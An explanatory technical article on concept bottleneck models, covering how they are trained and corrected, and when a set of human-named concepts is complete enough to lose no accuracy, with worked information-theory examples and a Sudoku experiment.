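# Concept completeness: when a model can reason through human concepts without losing accuracy

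## Concept bottlenecks and the question of completeness

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first uses the input to compute a value for each item on a fixed list of concepts, which are properties that people can name and check. It then computes the answer from those values alone. In bird identification, the standard example, the input is a photograph, the concepts are attributes such as "striped chest" or "curved beak", and the answer is a species. The model is usually compared with an ordinary image classifier, a black-box model that predicts the species directly from the pixels.

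Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the architecture its name and present form, but the idea is older. Face and animal recognition systems from 2009 already predicted attributes first, though neural networks without that step soon became more accurate. Interest has since returned. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on these models, about half of them from 2025.

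Much of this work uses one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, a single crowd worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird showed. Because these marks are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every photograph of that species the same attribute values, and dropped the attributes that too few species had, which left 112 yes-or-no concepts. Because the new labels are shared across a species, a photograph of a bird's back can be labelled "striped chest". Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the original and majority-vote labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a result on CUB depends a good deal on which set is used.

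### The two halves and how to train them

The first half of the model, the concept encoder *g*, maps an input *x* to a list of scores, ĉ = *g*(*x*), with one score per concept. The second half, the label predictor *f*, maps those scores to a label, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). The encoder is typically a large neural network, and how it computes a high score for "striped chest" is as opaque as in any other network. The label predictor is usually small, often a single weighted sum per species, so a person can see how much each concept counts towards each label. Koh and colleagues built such a model from an existing network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty for every mismatch between a neuron and its annotated concept.

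An attribute with several possible values, such as wing colour, becomes several yes-or-no concepts, one for each colour. Concept scores can be soft or hard. If the encoder puts the probability of a striped chest at 0.9, the label predictor receives 0.9 as a soft score, or 1 as a hard score after rounding. The exact value of a soft score can carry information about the species that the concept itself does not, which researchers call leakage.

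Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two halves:

- **Independent training** fits the halves separately. The encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts from photographs, and the label predictor learns to predict species from the annotated concepts. The label predictor therefore trains on true values but, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out, receives estimated probabilities in use.
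- **Sequential training** fits the encoder first and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's scores, errors included. The label predictor can adapt to concepts that the encoder often gets wrong.
- **Joint training** fits both halves at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy the training will give up for label accuracy. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into a black box with a narrow layer in the middle, and as λ grows without limit joint training approaches the sequential kind.

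### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with their own, and the label predictor recomputes the answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a sparrow. The encoder fails to detect the bird's striped chest, and the label predictor outputs the wrong species. A user who can see the stripes switches that concept on, and the output changes to the right species without retraining.

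This works cleanly only because the photograph affects the answer through the concept scores alone. If the model also has a side channel, a deliberate second path from the photograph to the label predictor, evidence about the chest may also reach the predictor that way. In that case, changing the score no longer changes everything the model uses about the chest.

Soft scores have no obvious value for "yes". The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues passed on raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so the researchers took the 95th percentile of a concept's scores in the training data as "yes" and the 5th percentile as "no". They also changed related concepts together, reasoning that a person looking at a wing reports its colour once rather than answering a separate question about each colour.

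The same researchers tested interventions on knee X-rays, where the model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing just two concept scores with the annotated values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. These values came from the dataset, and no radiologist took part. How well a model responds to correction also depends on how it was trained. The independently trained X-ray model did slightly worse than the others before any correction but best once all ten concepts were correct, since its label predictor had learned from true values. Supplying the true values slightly increased the error in one jointly trained model with a very small λ, whose concept scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after.

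An intervention changes a concept's score inside the model, and does not imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in the knee does not cause arthritis, but correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction because the two are correlated. An intervention also doesn't have to correct a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before it has processed the image. She could hardly give the model this hint by editing pixels.

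### What the bottleneck offers and what it costs

Concept bottlenecks are attractive mainly because people can inspect the basis of an answer and correct it. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where an expert remains responsible for the decision. Knab and colleagues add that concept bottlenecks also help engineers locate errors. When the model misidentifies a bird, engineers can check whether the encoder misjudged an attribute or the label predictor drew the wrong conclusion from correct attributes, and repair only the faulty part.

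Evidence that concepts help a model's users is recent and mixed. Bogani and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 705 participants. In one, people had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. They were right 73% of the time unaided, 79% with only the model's answer, 82% with the answer and six concepts, and 83% when they could also change the concepts. The gains from adding concepts to the answer were too small to be statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Those who did were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer, but this may be because more motivated participants were more likely to change concepts.

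The other experiment asked people to spot fraudulent emails and used vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure". Interventions did not improve accuracy, but seeing the concepts helped people reject the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

These benefits amount to a few percentage points, and a bottleneck can lower accuracy by as much. On birds, the black-box model of Koh and colleagues had an error rate of 17.5%. The bottleneck models had error rates of 19.9% with joint training, 24.0% with independent training and 24.3% with sequential training. The joint model comes close to the black box, but the independent one, which responds best to correction, makes over a third more mistakes. On the knee X-rays, however, the bottleneck models did as well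 as the black box or slightly better. Still, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that the design often lowers accuracy.

For many purposes, a drop in accuracy is enough to rule out a concept bottleneck. Citing user studies, Espinosa Zarlenga holds that people find a loss of accuracy highly undesirable even when it makes a model more interpretable. Accuracy is, in his view, the one thing everybody expects of a statistical model. A hospital choosing between two systems would need a strong reason to take the one that misses more cases. If the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, the hospital wouldn't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

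### The question of completeness

A bottleneck model can lose accuracy because its encoder predicts the concepts incorrectly or because its label predictor is too simple. Better training or a larger network may fix either problem, but a missing concept is harder to fix. If two species differ only in the shape of the tail and no concept describes tails, the model cannot tell them apart even when every concept value is correct. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised an early concern that reducing a rich input to a short list of concepts may discard information that the experts who wrote the list did not think to include.

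A concept set is complete, or sufficient, if it contains all the information in the input about the answer. Knab and colleagues note that completeness is an implicit assumption of the concept bottleneck architecture. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets seldom satisfy it, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need.

The term "completeness" in this sense comes from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019; usually cited as 2020). The paper proposed a completeness score, which measures how much of a trained black-box model's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. Earlier methods could show only that a concept was related to a model's output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that several concepts may each be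 mildly related to the output while the most important one is still undiscovered.

"Completeness" also has three technical meanings unrelated to this question. In feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features, the completeness axiom requires the shares to sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a chosen baseline input. In disentanglement research, which seeks internal representations whose parts correspond to separate factors such as colour and size, completeness is the degree to which a single part captures each factor. In mathematical statistics, a statistic is complete for a family of distributions if any function of it that averages zero under every member of the family equals zero with probability one.

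### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much a concept set leaves out, one needs a unit, and information theory provides the bit. Suppose a marsh holds only Savannah and Le Conte's sparrows, in equal numbers, and let *Y* be the species of the next bird that someone photographs. The entropy of *Y* measures how uncertain the species is before anyone looks:

H(*Y*) = −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*)

With two equally likely species, the entropy is 1 bit, which is the uncertainty removed by learning the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. If nine birds in ten were Savannah sparrows, guessing that species would usually be right, and the entropy would fall to about 0.47 bits. If the marsh had only one species, the entropy would be zero.

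Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once something else is known. In this example, the two species are again equally common, and the concept set *C* has one member, "striped chest". The value is "yes" for 80% of the Savannah sparrows and 20% of the Le Conte's sparrows (these figures are invented). A bird with a "yes" is then a Savannah sparrow with probability 0.8, and a bird with a "no" is a Le Conte's sparrow with the same probability. About 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain in either case, so H(*Y*|*C*) ≈ 0.72.

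The mutual information between species and concept is the reduction in entropy, I(*Y*;*C*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*C*), which here is about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when knowing one quantity doesn't change the probabilities of the other.

Completeness concerns a conditional version of this quantity. Let *X* be the photograph. Then

I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) = H(*Y*|*C*) − H(*Y*|*X*,*C*)

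is the information about the species that the photograph would still give to someone who already knew the concept values. It is the missing information of the concept set. If the photographs are sharp enough to settle the species every time, H(*Y*|*X*,*C*) is zero and the missing information is the full 0.72 bits. But suppose the birds are so far away that the photographs show nothing useful except whether the chest is striped. The photograph then adds nothing to the concept, the missing information is zero, and the same one-item list is complete, even though the best possible guess is wrong one time in five. A concept set can only fall short of what the input contains.

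A concept can also carry information about the species without improving accuracy. Suppose again that nine in ten birds are Savannah sparrows, and that a concept raises the probability of that species to 95% in four out of five photographs and lowers it to 70% in the rest. The concept carries about 0.06 bits about the species, but "Savannah" is still the best guess for every photograph, so accuracy is 90% with or without the concept.

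## The condition under which a bottleneck loses nothing

A concept set loses nothing about the label when its missing information is zero:

I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) = 0

Statisticians call this condition sufficiency. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) introduced it as a criterion for summaries of data. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and reports only that seven came up heads. The report leaves out the order of the tosses, but the order gives no further evidence about the coin's bias, because for any given bias, every sequence of seven heads and three tails is equally probable. The count is therefore a sufficient statistic for the bias. In a concept bottleneck, the photograph corresponds to the ten tosses, the species to the bias, and the concept values to the count.

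Sufficiency means that p(*y*|*c*,*x*) = p(*y*|*c*) for every species and every photograph that can occur. If the concept values depend only on the photograph, we can sort all possible photographs into groups that share the same values. The concept set is sufficient if, within each group, every photograph gives the same probability for each species.

Sufficiency has to be judged for the whole list of concepts, not one concept at a time. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example. The input is a row of fair coin tosses, each toss is one concept, and the label is whether the number of heads is odd. All the tosses together determine the label, but if any one is left out, odd and even are equally likely, so the missing information rises from zero to one bit. Each toss on its own carries no information about the label, so someone who screened the concepts individually would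 discard them all.

### What an incomplete set costs

The label predictor works from the concept scores Ĉ, which the encoder computes from the photograph. However large the encoder is, this computation cannot add information about the species. The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information in two things together is the information in one plus whatever the other adds to it. Applied to the photograph and the scores in both orders, the rule gives

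I(*Y*;*X*) + I(*Y*;Ĉ|*X*) = I(*Y*;Ĉ) + I(*Y*;*X*|Ĉ)

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who has the photograph could run the encoder and obtain the scores. What remains is

I(*Y*;*X*|Ĉ) = I(*Y*;*X*) − I(*Y*;Ĉ)

Györfi, Linder and Walk derive the equality this way in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (2023). The left side is never negative, so the scores can hold at most as much information about the species as the photograph does. This result, the data processing inequality, also covers an encoder that adds random noise to its scores, as long as the noise is independent of the species given the photograph.

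The effect of the lost information can be measured exactly in log-loss, a standard score for probabilistic predictions. The log-loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct species. Log-loss is 0 bits if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and about 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

Take all the photographs that receive the same scores ĉ, and let p(*y*|*ĉ*) be the actual share of each species among them. If the label predictor outputs some other list of probabilities *q*, its average log-loss on this group is the entropy of the true shares plus a penalty for the mismatch. The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals the true shares and positive otherwise. The lowest average log-loss that any predictor can reach from the scores is therefore H(*Y*|Ĉ). From the photograph itself it is H(*Y*|*X*), and the difference is

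H(*Y*|Ĉ) − H(*Y*|*X*) = I(*Y*;*X*|Ĉ)

In the marsh with two equally common sparrows, a striped chest points to the right species 80% of the time. The best prediction from that concept assigns 80% probability to the more likely species. Its log loss is 0.32 bits when that species is correct and 2.32 bits when it is not, for an average of 0.72 bits. If the photographs are sharp enough to identify the species, the best prediction from the photograph has zero loss. Predicting from the concept instead therefore raises the average loss by 0.72 bits, which equals the information about the species that the photograph contains and the concept leaves out.

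Neural-network classifiers are usually trained to minimise this same quantity, called cross-entropy. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) show in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that minimising it amounts to maximising the mutual information between the model's internal representation and the label. The missing information is therefore a gap in the training loss that a better label predictor cannot close. This gap is I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) when the encoder returns the true concept values, but errors in predicting the concepts can change it.

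### When annotators know more than the image shows

The argument so far needs scores computed from the photograph. Annotated concept values may come from elsewhere. An annotator may have seen the bird in the field, heard it sing or looked at other pictures of it. The term I(*Y*;*C*|*X*) is then no longer zero, and the chain rule gives

I(*Y*;*X*) − I(*Y*;*C*) = I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) − I(*Y*;*C*|*X*)

The photograph's advantage over the concepts in predicting the species equals what the photograph adds to the concepts minus what the concepts add to the photograph. If the annotators' extra knowledge adds enough to the concepts, the difference is negative, and an incomplete concept set predicts the species better than the photograph does.

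Suppose the photographs from the marsh point to the right species only 80% of the time. The only concept is "buzzing song", which an annotator judged by ear, and it points to the right species 95% of the time. Given the species, their errors are independent. The photograph then carries 0.28 bits about the species, and the song carries 0.71. The concept set is incomplete, because the photograph would add 0.06 bits to it. But the song adds 0.49 bits to the photograph, so the best predictor that uses only the concept is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the best predictor that uses only the photograph.

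Something similar happens with CUB's majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. If no two species share the same list of values, the annotated concepts identify the species with certainty, even when the photograph is too blurred to use. A label predictor can then score very well on annotated values even though no encoder could compute those values from the photographs. The data processing inequality still limits a model that works alone, but a person who intervenes can exceed that limit by supplying outside knowledge, as the radiologist does in Espinosa Zarlenga's example.

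### Sufficiency and other decisions

A user may care about something other than log-loss. For example, a park ranger who wants to close a path only when a rare sparrow is nearby might consider a missed sparrow far worse than a needless closure. A theorem about comparing sources of evidence covers all such cases.

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman called one source more informative than another if, for every way of penalizing mistakes, it can achieve any expected penalty that the other can. Building on their work, Blackwell (1951) proposed a different comparison in *Comparison of Experiments*. One source is sufficient for another if a person can use it to imitate the other, adding randomness where necessary but without looking at the answer. Blackwell showed that a sufficient source is always more informative. Sherman and Stein then proved the two comparisons equivalent for experiments with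 finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

Suppose a concept set is sufficient, and someone who knows only a bird's concept values picks a photograph at random from all those with the same values. It probably shows a different bird, but it is as good a guide to the original bird's species as the original photograph, because photographs with the same concept values carry no further evidence about the species. Any rule for acting on photographs therefore has the same expected loss when she applies it to the substitute. This makes a sufficient concept set as good as the photograph for every decision whose outcome depends on the species.

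Györfi and colleagues also prove the converse. They call a transformation of the input universally lossless if it leaves the lowest achievable expected loss unchanged for every loss function, and they show that only sufficient transformations qualify. They also show that when an investor sees only a summary of the available data, the growth rate of her wealth falls by at most the missing information. If the summary leaves out 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), her wealth grows by at most about 1% less per trading period.

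Which of two incomplete concept sets is better can depend on how they are used. Suppose half the sparrows in the marsh have a leg ring whose colour gives the species, and compare the concept "ring colour" with the concept "striped chest". Ring colour carries 0.5 bits about the species and allows 75% accuracy, since it settles half the cases and leaves a 50% chance of guessing right in the rest. The chest carries only 0.28 bits but allows 80% accuracy. The chest is therefore better for naming as many birds as possible correctly, while the ring is better for someone who may act only when certain, because the chest never identifies the species with certainty.

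Blackwell's 1953 paper shows that, when there are only two possible answers, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. If the ranger is looking for Le Conte's sparrows and can accept no false alarms, she finds half of them by the ring and none by the chest. If she can accept false alarms on 20% of the Savannah sparrows, she finds 70% of the Le Conte's sparrows by the ring and 80% by the chest.

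### Accuracy asks for less

A concept set can preserve accuracy without being sufficient. Suppose two kinds of X-ray are equally common, and the probability of disease is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. A concept list that does not distinguish them merges them into one group, in which the probability is 0.75. The best guess is "disease" for every X-ray, before and after the merger, so accuracy stays at 75%. But the lowest achievable log-loss rises from 0.72 to 0.81 bits, so the missing information is about 0.09 bits.

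The loss changes the decisions of some users. A surgeon who operates only when the probability exceeds 0.8 would operate on patients with the first kind of X-ray. If she sees only the concepts, every patient has a probability of 0.75 and she operates on nobody.

Merging inputs doesn't reduce the best achievable accuracy if one label is the best guess for all of them. Log-loss is unaffected only if the merged inputs all have the same label probabilities. So if the best predictor from the concepts is as accurate as the best predictor from the inputs, that is only weak evidence that the concept set is complete. But if the concepts depend only on the input, a drop in the best achievable accuracy proves that they are missing information about the label.

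Györfi and colleagues give a limit on how much accuracy can fall. The best achievable error rate rises by at most

√(½ · I(*Y*;*X*|*C*))

with the missing information in nats. The bound also holds for noisy scores in place of *C*. It is rather loose. For the two kinds of X-ray it allows a loss of 18 percentage points, where the true loss is zero. Missing information of 0.01 bits could, as far as the bound goes, cost about 6 points, and to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point the missing information must be below about 0.0003 bits.

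If the input always determines the label, as a sharp photograph of a bird may, then preserving accuracy is equivalent to preserving information about the label. The best predictor from the input is always right, so a concept set that matches its accuracy must also determine the label every time, and no information is missing. The distinction between accuracy and information matters more in tasks such as medical prognosis, where even the best reading of an image leaves real doubt.

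### How short a complete list can be

A list of *k* yes-or-no concepts has at most 2ᵏ combinations of values, so it carries at most *k* bits. If 200 species are equally common and a photograph always determines the species, a complete list needs log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits, and so at least eight concepts. Seven concepts give at most 128 combinations for 200 species, so accuracy can't exceed 64% and at least 0.64 bits are missing. The same limit applies to any representation. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) states that the encoding cannot be smaller than the information about the label that it has to hold.

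A list of real concepts has to be longer than this. A concept carries a full bit only if it is true of half the birds. If each concept is true of just one bird in twenty, it carries at most 0.29 bits, and a complete list for 200 species needs at least 27 of them. Concepts also overlap. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of "black", which implies "dark colour", so a list containing both carries less information than if the two were unrelated. CUB's 112 concepts are far above the minimum, but that does not show the list is complete, because the counting argument can only rule out lists that are too short.

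The bound also assumes hard scores. A single soft score could take 200 distinguishable values, one for each species, so a short list of soft scores can look complete when the concepts are not.

### Complete sets that explain nothing

Eight concepts would be enough to identify 200 species if each species had a number and the concepts were its binary digits. The list would be complete, but "the third digit of the species number is 1" doesn't describe anything a person can see in a bird. More simply, the species itself could be the only concept. The missing information would then be zero, because the photograph adds no information about the species once someone knows it.

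A model's probabilities can play the same role. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, notes that the posterior, the full list of label probabilities given the input, is always a sufficient statistic, which means it contains all the information about the label that the input does. But a bottleneck whose only "concepts" are the probabilities of the 200 species is still a black-box model.

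The definition of sufficiency doesn't refer to people, so high completeness is not evidence that an explanation is good. The concepts must also be properties that people can check without already knowing the answer. Concepts meet this requirement to different degrees. For example, "looks like a sparrow" is closer to the label than "striped chest" is.

### Sufficient and minimal

A sufficient representation may also hold a lot of information that is irrelevant to the label. For example, a complete list of concepts for sparrows stays complete if someone adds "photographed in sunlight". A representation is minimal sufficient if it holds only what it needs to be sufficient.

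*Domain Feature Collapse* splits the information that a representation *Z* holds about the input into a relevant and an irrelevant part:

I(*X*;*Z*) = I(*Z*;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Z*|*Y*)

If sunlight is unrelated to the species and to the other concepts, adding it to the list increases only the second term.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's information bottleneck method formalises the search for the shortest description of an input that keeps everything about its label. It chooses *Z* to minimise I(*X*;*Z*) − β·I(*Z*;*Y*), where β sets the weight of a bit about the label relative to a bit stored about the input. When the input determines the label, the method is unhelpful for finding concepts. For β below 1 the best representation is a constant, which holds no information, and for β above 1 it is the label itself. At exactly 1, many representations between these extremes tie. Kolchinsky and colleagues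 found this result first, and Armstrong later derived it as a special case of a more general theorem.

As Armstrong points out, every sufficient statistic determines the posterior, so the posterior contains no information that a sufficient statistic could omit. "Striped chest" and "curved beak" are useful to a person partly because they describe the bird in more detail than its species name does. Some of that detail adds no information about the label, so a search for the most compact complete description would remove it.

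Minimality is more useful when it is applied to each concept score separately and defined relative to the concept instead of the label. Almudévar and colleagues point out that ordinary training requires only that each concept can be recovered from its score. In the worst case, a score with enough capacity could meet this requirement while encoding the entire photograph. They want each score to be minimal sufficient for its own concept, so that the score for "striped chest" holds everything about that concept and nothing else. Minimality requires I(*Zⱼ*;*X*|*Cⱼ*) = 0, where *Zⱼ* is the score for concept *Cⱼ*. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tries to achieve minimality, by limiting the information that passes from input to concepts. Training for minimality keeps unrelated information out of the scores, but it does not supply information that the concept list lacks.

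### Complete for which task

A concept set that is complete for one label may be useless for another. Attributes that identify a bird's species may not show its age, its sex or the season of the photo. Armstrong stresses that one has to check sufficiency separately for each task.

No short list of concepts could be complete for all tasks at once. One possible task is to reproduce the input, where *Y* = *X*. The missing information is then I(*X*;*X*|*C*) = H(*X*|*C*), which is zero only if the concept values determine every pixel of the photograph.

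*Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) proves an approximate version of this point. It measures the harm from replacing an input with features as the largest change in achievable loss over all decision problems, relative to the size of the losses. The harm on any task is at most the harm on the task of recovering the input. Features that nearly preserve the input therefore do little harm on any task, but a list of concepts short enough for a person to read will seldom preserve that much.

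Completeness also depends on the data. A list of concepts that is complete for photographs of distant sparrows can be incomplete for photographs taken with a better camera, and adding a third species can make a list that was complete for two incomplete.

### Complete for the true label or for a model's output

The label *Y* can stand for the correct answer or for an existing model's output. Someone building a concept bottleneck wants to know whether the concepts are sufficient for the correct answer, while someone explaining a trained black-box model wants to know whether they are sufficient for that model's output, right or wrong. Yeh and colleagues define sufficient concepts in the second sense, reasoning that if the concepts do not account for the output, the model is probably using other information. They note that the same approach works for the correct answer.

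Either condition can hold without the other. The same review describes an experiment with pictures of objects, such as cabs and cucumbers, that had a caption printed at the bottom. Adding noise to the pictures or to the captions produced some models that relied only on the object and others that relied only on the caption. For a model that relies only on the caption, the concept "the caption is 'cab'" can account for every prediction of "cab", but if the captions are often wrong, the same concept is a poor guide to whether the picture shows a cab. A full description of the vehicle might be enough to identify the object and still fail to predict that model's output.

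Completeness for the model and completeness for the task are equivalent when the concepts depend only on the input and the model outputs the true posterior. In that case, a concept set that determines the model's output is sufficient for the correct label, and the converse holds because every sufficient statistic determines the posterior. When a model's probabilities are wrong, a concept set can be complete for the model but incomplete for the task.

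## Why a complete concept set can still cost accuracy, or gain it

If a concept set is complete, the photograph adds no information about the species beyond the true concept values. But the label predictor in a bottleneck model receives only the encoder's scores. When a photograph determines every concept value and the encoder scores them all correctly, the scores equal the true values and the model loses no accuracy. In practice, some photographs leave a concept uncertain and encoders make mistakes, so the scores can lack information about the species even when the concept set is complete.

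### Why one probability per concept may not be enough

Suppose a photograph *x* leaves several combinations of concept values possible. The probability of a species is then an average over those combinations, weighted by how probable the photograph makes each one:

P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*c*,*x*) P(*c*|*x*)

The sum runs over whole combinations *c*, such as "striped chest, straight beak, no crest". If the concept set is complete, the photograph adds nothing once *c* is known, so P(*y*|*c*,*x*) equals P(*y*|*c*) and

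P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*c*) P(*c*|*x*)

A label predictor can learn P(*y*|*c*) from annotated examples. The other factor, P(*c*|*x*), is a joint distribution, with one probability for every combination of concept values. For CUB's 112 concepts, that would be 2¹¹² probabilities, or about 5 × 10³³. A standard encoder outputs only one score per concept.

An invented pair of species shows what can go wrong. In the first species, the wing and tail are the same colour, either both brown or both grey. In the second, one is brown and the other grey. The concepts are "brown wing" and "brown tail", and each is true of half the birds in each species. The label is the exclusive-or of the two concepts, so a bird belongs to the second species if exactly one is true. The concept set is complete because the concept values determine the species.

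Now suppose that odd lighting has distorted the colours. A photograph still shows whether wing and tail match, but not which colour is which.

| Photograph | Possible values (wing, tail) | P(brown wing) | P(brown tail) | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: colours match | yes–yes or no–no, 50% each | 0.5 | 0.5 | first |
| *b*: colours differ | yes–no or no–yes, 50% each | 0.5 | 0.5 | second |

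The label predictor receives the same two numbers for every photograph. If the species are equally common, it can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. A black-box model can learn to check whether the colours match and be right every time. The missing information I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) is zero, but I(*Y*;*X*|Ĉ) is one bit.

More training would not help, because both of the encoder's probabilities are already correct. Correcting one concept would not help either. If a person reports that the wing is brown, the predictor still has only a 50% probability for the tail. The model needs either the joint distribution or another concept, "wing and tail match", which can be determined from the photograph. A jointly trained encoder could also signal a match by moving its scores away from 0.5, but that would be leakage.

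In a less extreme case, a bird belongs to a rare species only if two concepts are both true, and the photograph gives each a probability of 0.7. If the concepts are independent given the photograph, the probability that both are true is 0.49. If they always occur together, it is 0.7, and if they overlap as little as possible, it is 0.4. The best guess about the species depends on how the concepts are related, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities.

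Separate probabilities are enough in two situations. If the concepts are independent given the photograph, multiplying their probabilities recovers the joint distribution. If P(*y*|*c*) is a weighted sum of the concept values, applying the same weights to the separate probabilities gives the exact answer, even if the concepts depend on each other. Most label predictors compute a weighted sum but then pass it through a nonlinear function to turn it into probabilities, so using the separate probabilities in place of the concept values gives only an approximate answer.

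### What rounding loses

Hard scores discard the difference between a confident "yes" and a doubtful one. Suppose the two concepts that the rare species requires are independent given the photograph. In clear photographs of candidates, each concept has a probability of 0.9, so the bird belongs to the rare species with probability 0.81. In blurred photographs, each concept has a probability of 0.6, so the probability of the rare species is 0.36.

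With soft scores, the best predictor answers "rare" for the clear photographs and "not rare" for the blurred ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right 72.5% of the time. Rounding turns every score into 1, so the predictor can no longer distinguish the two kinds. The best it can do is answer "rare" every time, which is right 58.5% of the time. Rounding therefore lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the encoder's scores had all been close to 0 or 1, rounding would have reduced accuracy very little.

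Changing the format of concept scores can lower accuracy without losing information. Koh and colleagues trained a joint bird model that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded raw scores. Its error rate was 22.4%, versus 19.9% with raw scores. Either format can be computed from the other, so they carry the same information. The researchers suspect that squeezing the scores into a fixed range made training harder. But interventions worked better with probabilities, because a person could enter a concept's value directly.

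### How small errors add up

An encoder can be accurate on each concept and still get most inputs wrong somewhere. If it misjudges each of *m* concepts with probability ε, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 27 concepts, an error rate of 1% affects about 24% of inputs, and an error rate of 3% affects about 56%.

How much concept errors reduce accuracy depends on the rule that links concepts to labels. The encoder in Koh and colleagues' independent bird model got 3.4% of concept values wrong, or nearly four of the 112 concepts in an average photograph. The model still named 76% of the birds correctly, because many concepts help to identify each species and one mistake seldom outweighs the rest. When a rule requires every condition to hold, a single mistake can change the label. If 27 independent conditions each hold with probability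 97%, all of them hold with probability 44%. The best answer is then "no", even though each condition rounds to "yes".

### The Sudoku experiment

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a task whose concept set is complete by construction. The input is an image of a filled-in Sudoku grid, with some digits printed and the others handwritten, and the label is whether the solution is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The solution is valid when all 27 are true.

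The researchers generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, and used 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They repeated the experiment ten times. Each model could decline to answer and leave a board to a person. The researchers used the validation boards to set each model's confidence threshold, aiming for 99% accuracy on the boards it answered. They then measured its coverage, the share of test boards it answered.

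The bottleneck model's coverage was 79.8%, compared with 2.6% for the black-box model. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the black-box model's confidence was rarely high enough for it to make a prediction because it had to learn the whole validity rule at once. The bottleneck model could learn to check each group separately and then learn how to combine the checks.

The comparison favours the bottleneck in other ways too. Its training data included 27 concept labels for every board, or 16,200 in all, while the black-box model had only 600 validity labels. The bottleneck's encoder also had the rows, columns and blocks built in, whereas the black-box network received a plain 9 × 9 grid and had to learn them. The experiment therefore shows the combined value of the concept labels, the built-in structure and the bottleneck, without separating them.

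These figures come from images with 50 pixels along each side of a cell, where the handwriting is legible. At 10 pixels, the bottleneck model's coverage fell to 58.8%, while the black-box model's stayed low, at 4.3%. With a lower accuracy target of 90%, the bottleneck model's coverage fell only from 99.4% to 94.5%.

The drop in resolution reduced the encoder's accuracy per concept from 97.5% to 92.3% but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25.4% to 58.7%. If the concept errors had been independent, those shares would have been about 50% and 89%. They were lower because one misread digit can make the concepts for its row, column and block wrong, so several errors tend to fall on the same board. The assumption of independence fits the digits better. The digit reader misread 0.3% of digits at the higher resolution and 1.1% at the lower one. Over 81 cells, independent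 errors at those rates would affect about 22% and 59% of boards, close to the observed shares.

Some of the loss came from the label predictor. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model still declined 42% of the boards it had declined at the higher resolution. Its label predictor, a logistic regression, gave invalid boards with just two broken constraints an average 89% probability of being valid. A complete concept list with perfect values was not enough, because the predictor had not learned the rule precisely from 600 boards.

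When people know the rule, they can use it as the label predictor instead of training one. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with clean digits as input and deliberately flipped 30% of the validity labels in the training data. The black-box model lost about 20 points of accuracy, and a bottleneck with a learned label predictor lost about five. A bottleneck with the written rule lost no accuracy because it never used those labels.

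### Why limited data can favour a bottleneck

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible black-box model would learn P(*y*|*x*), and by the data processing inequality, no bottleneck working from the same input could beat it. With limited data, both models fall short of the best they could achieve, and the black-box model may fall further short. Concept labels give a bottleneck model more information about each training example than the final label does. For example, the label "invalid" does not identify which row of a Sudoku board is wrong. The label predictor also has fewer inputs than a model that works from pixels.

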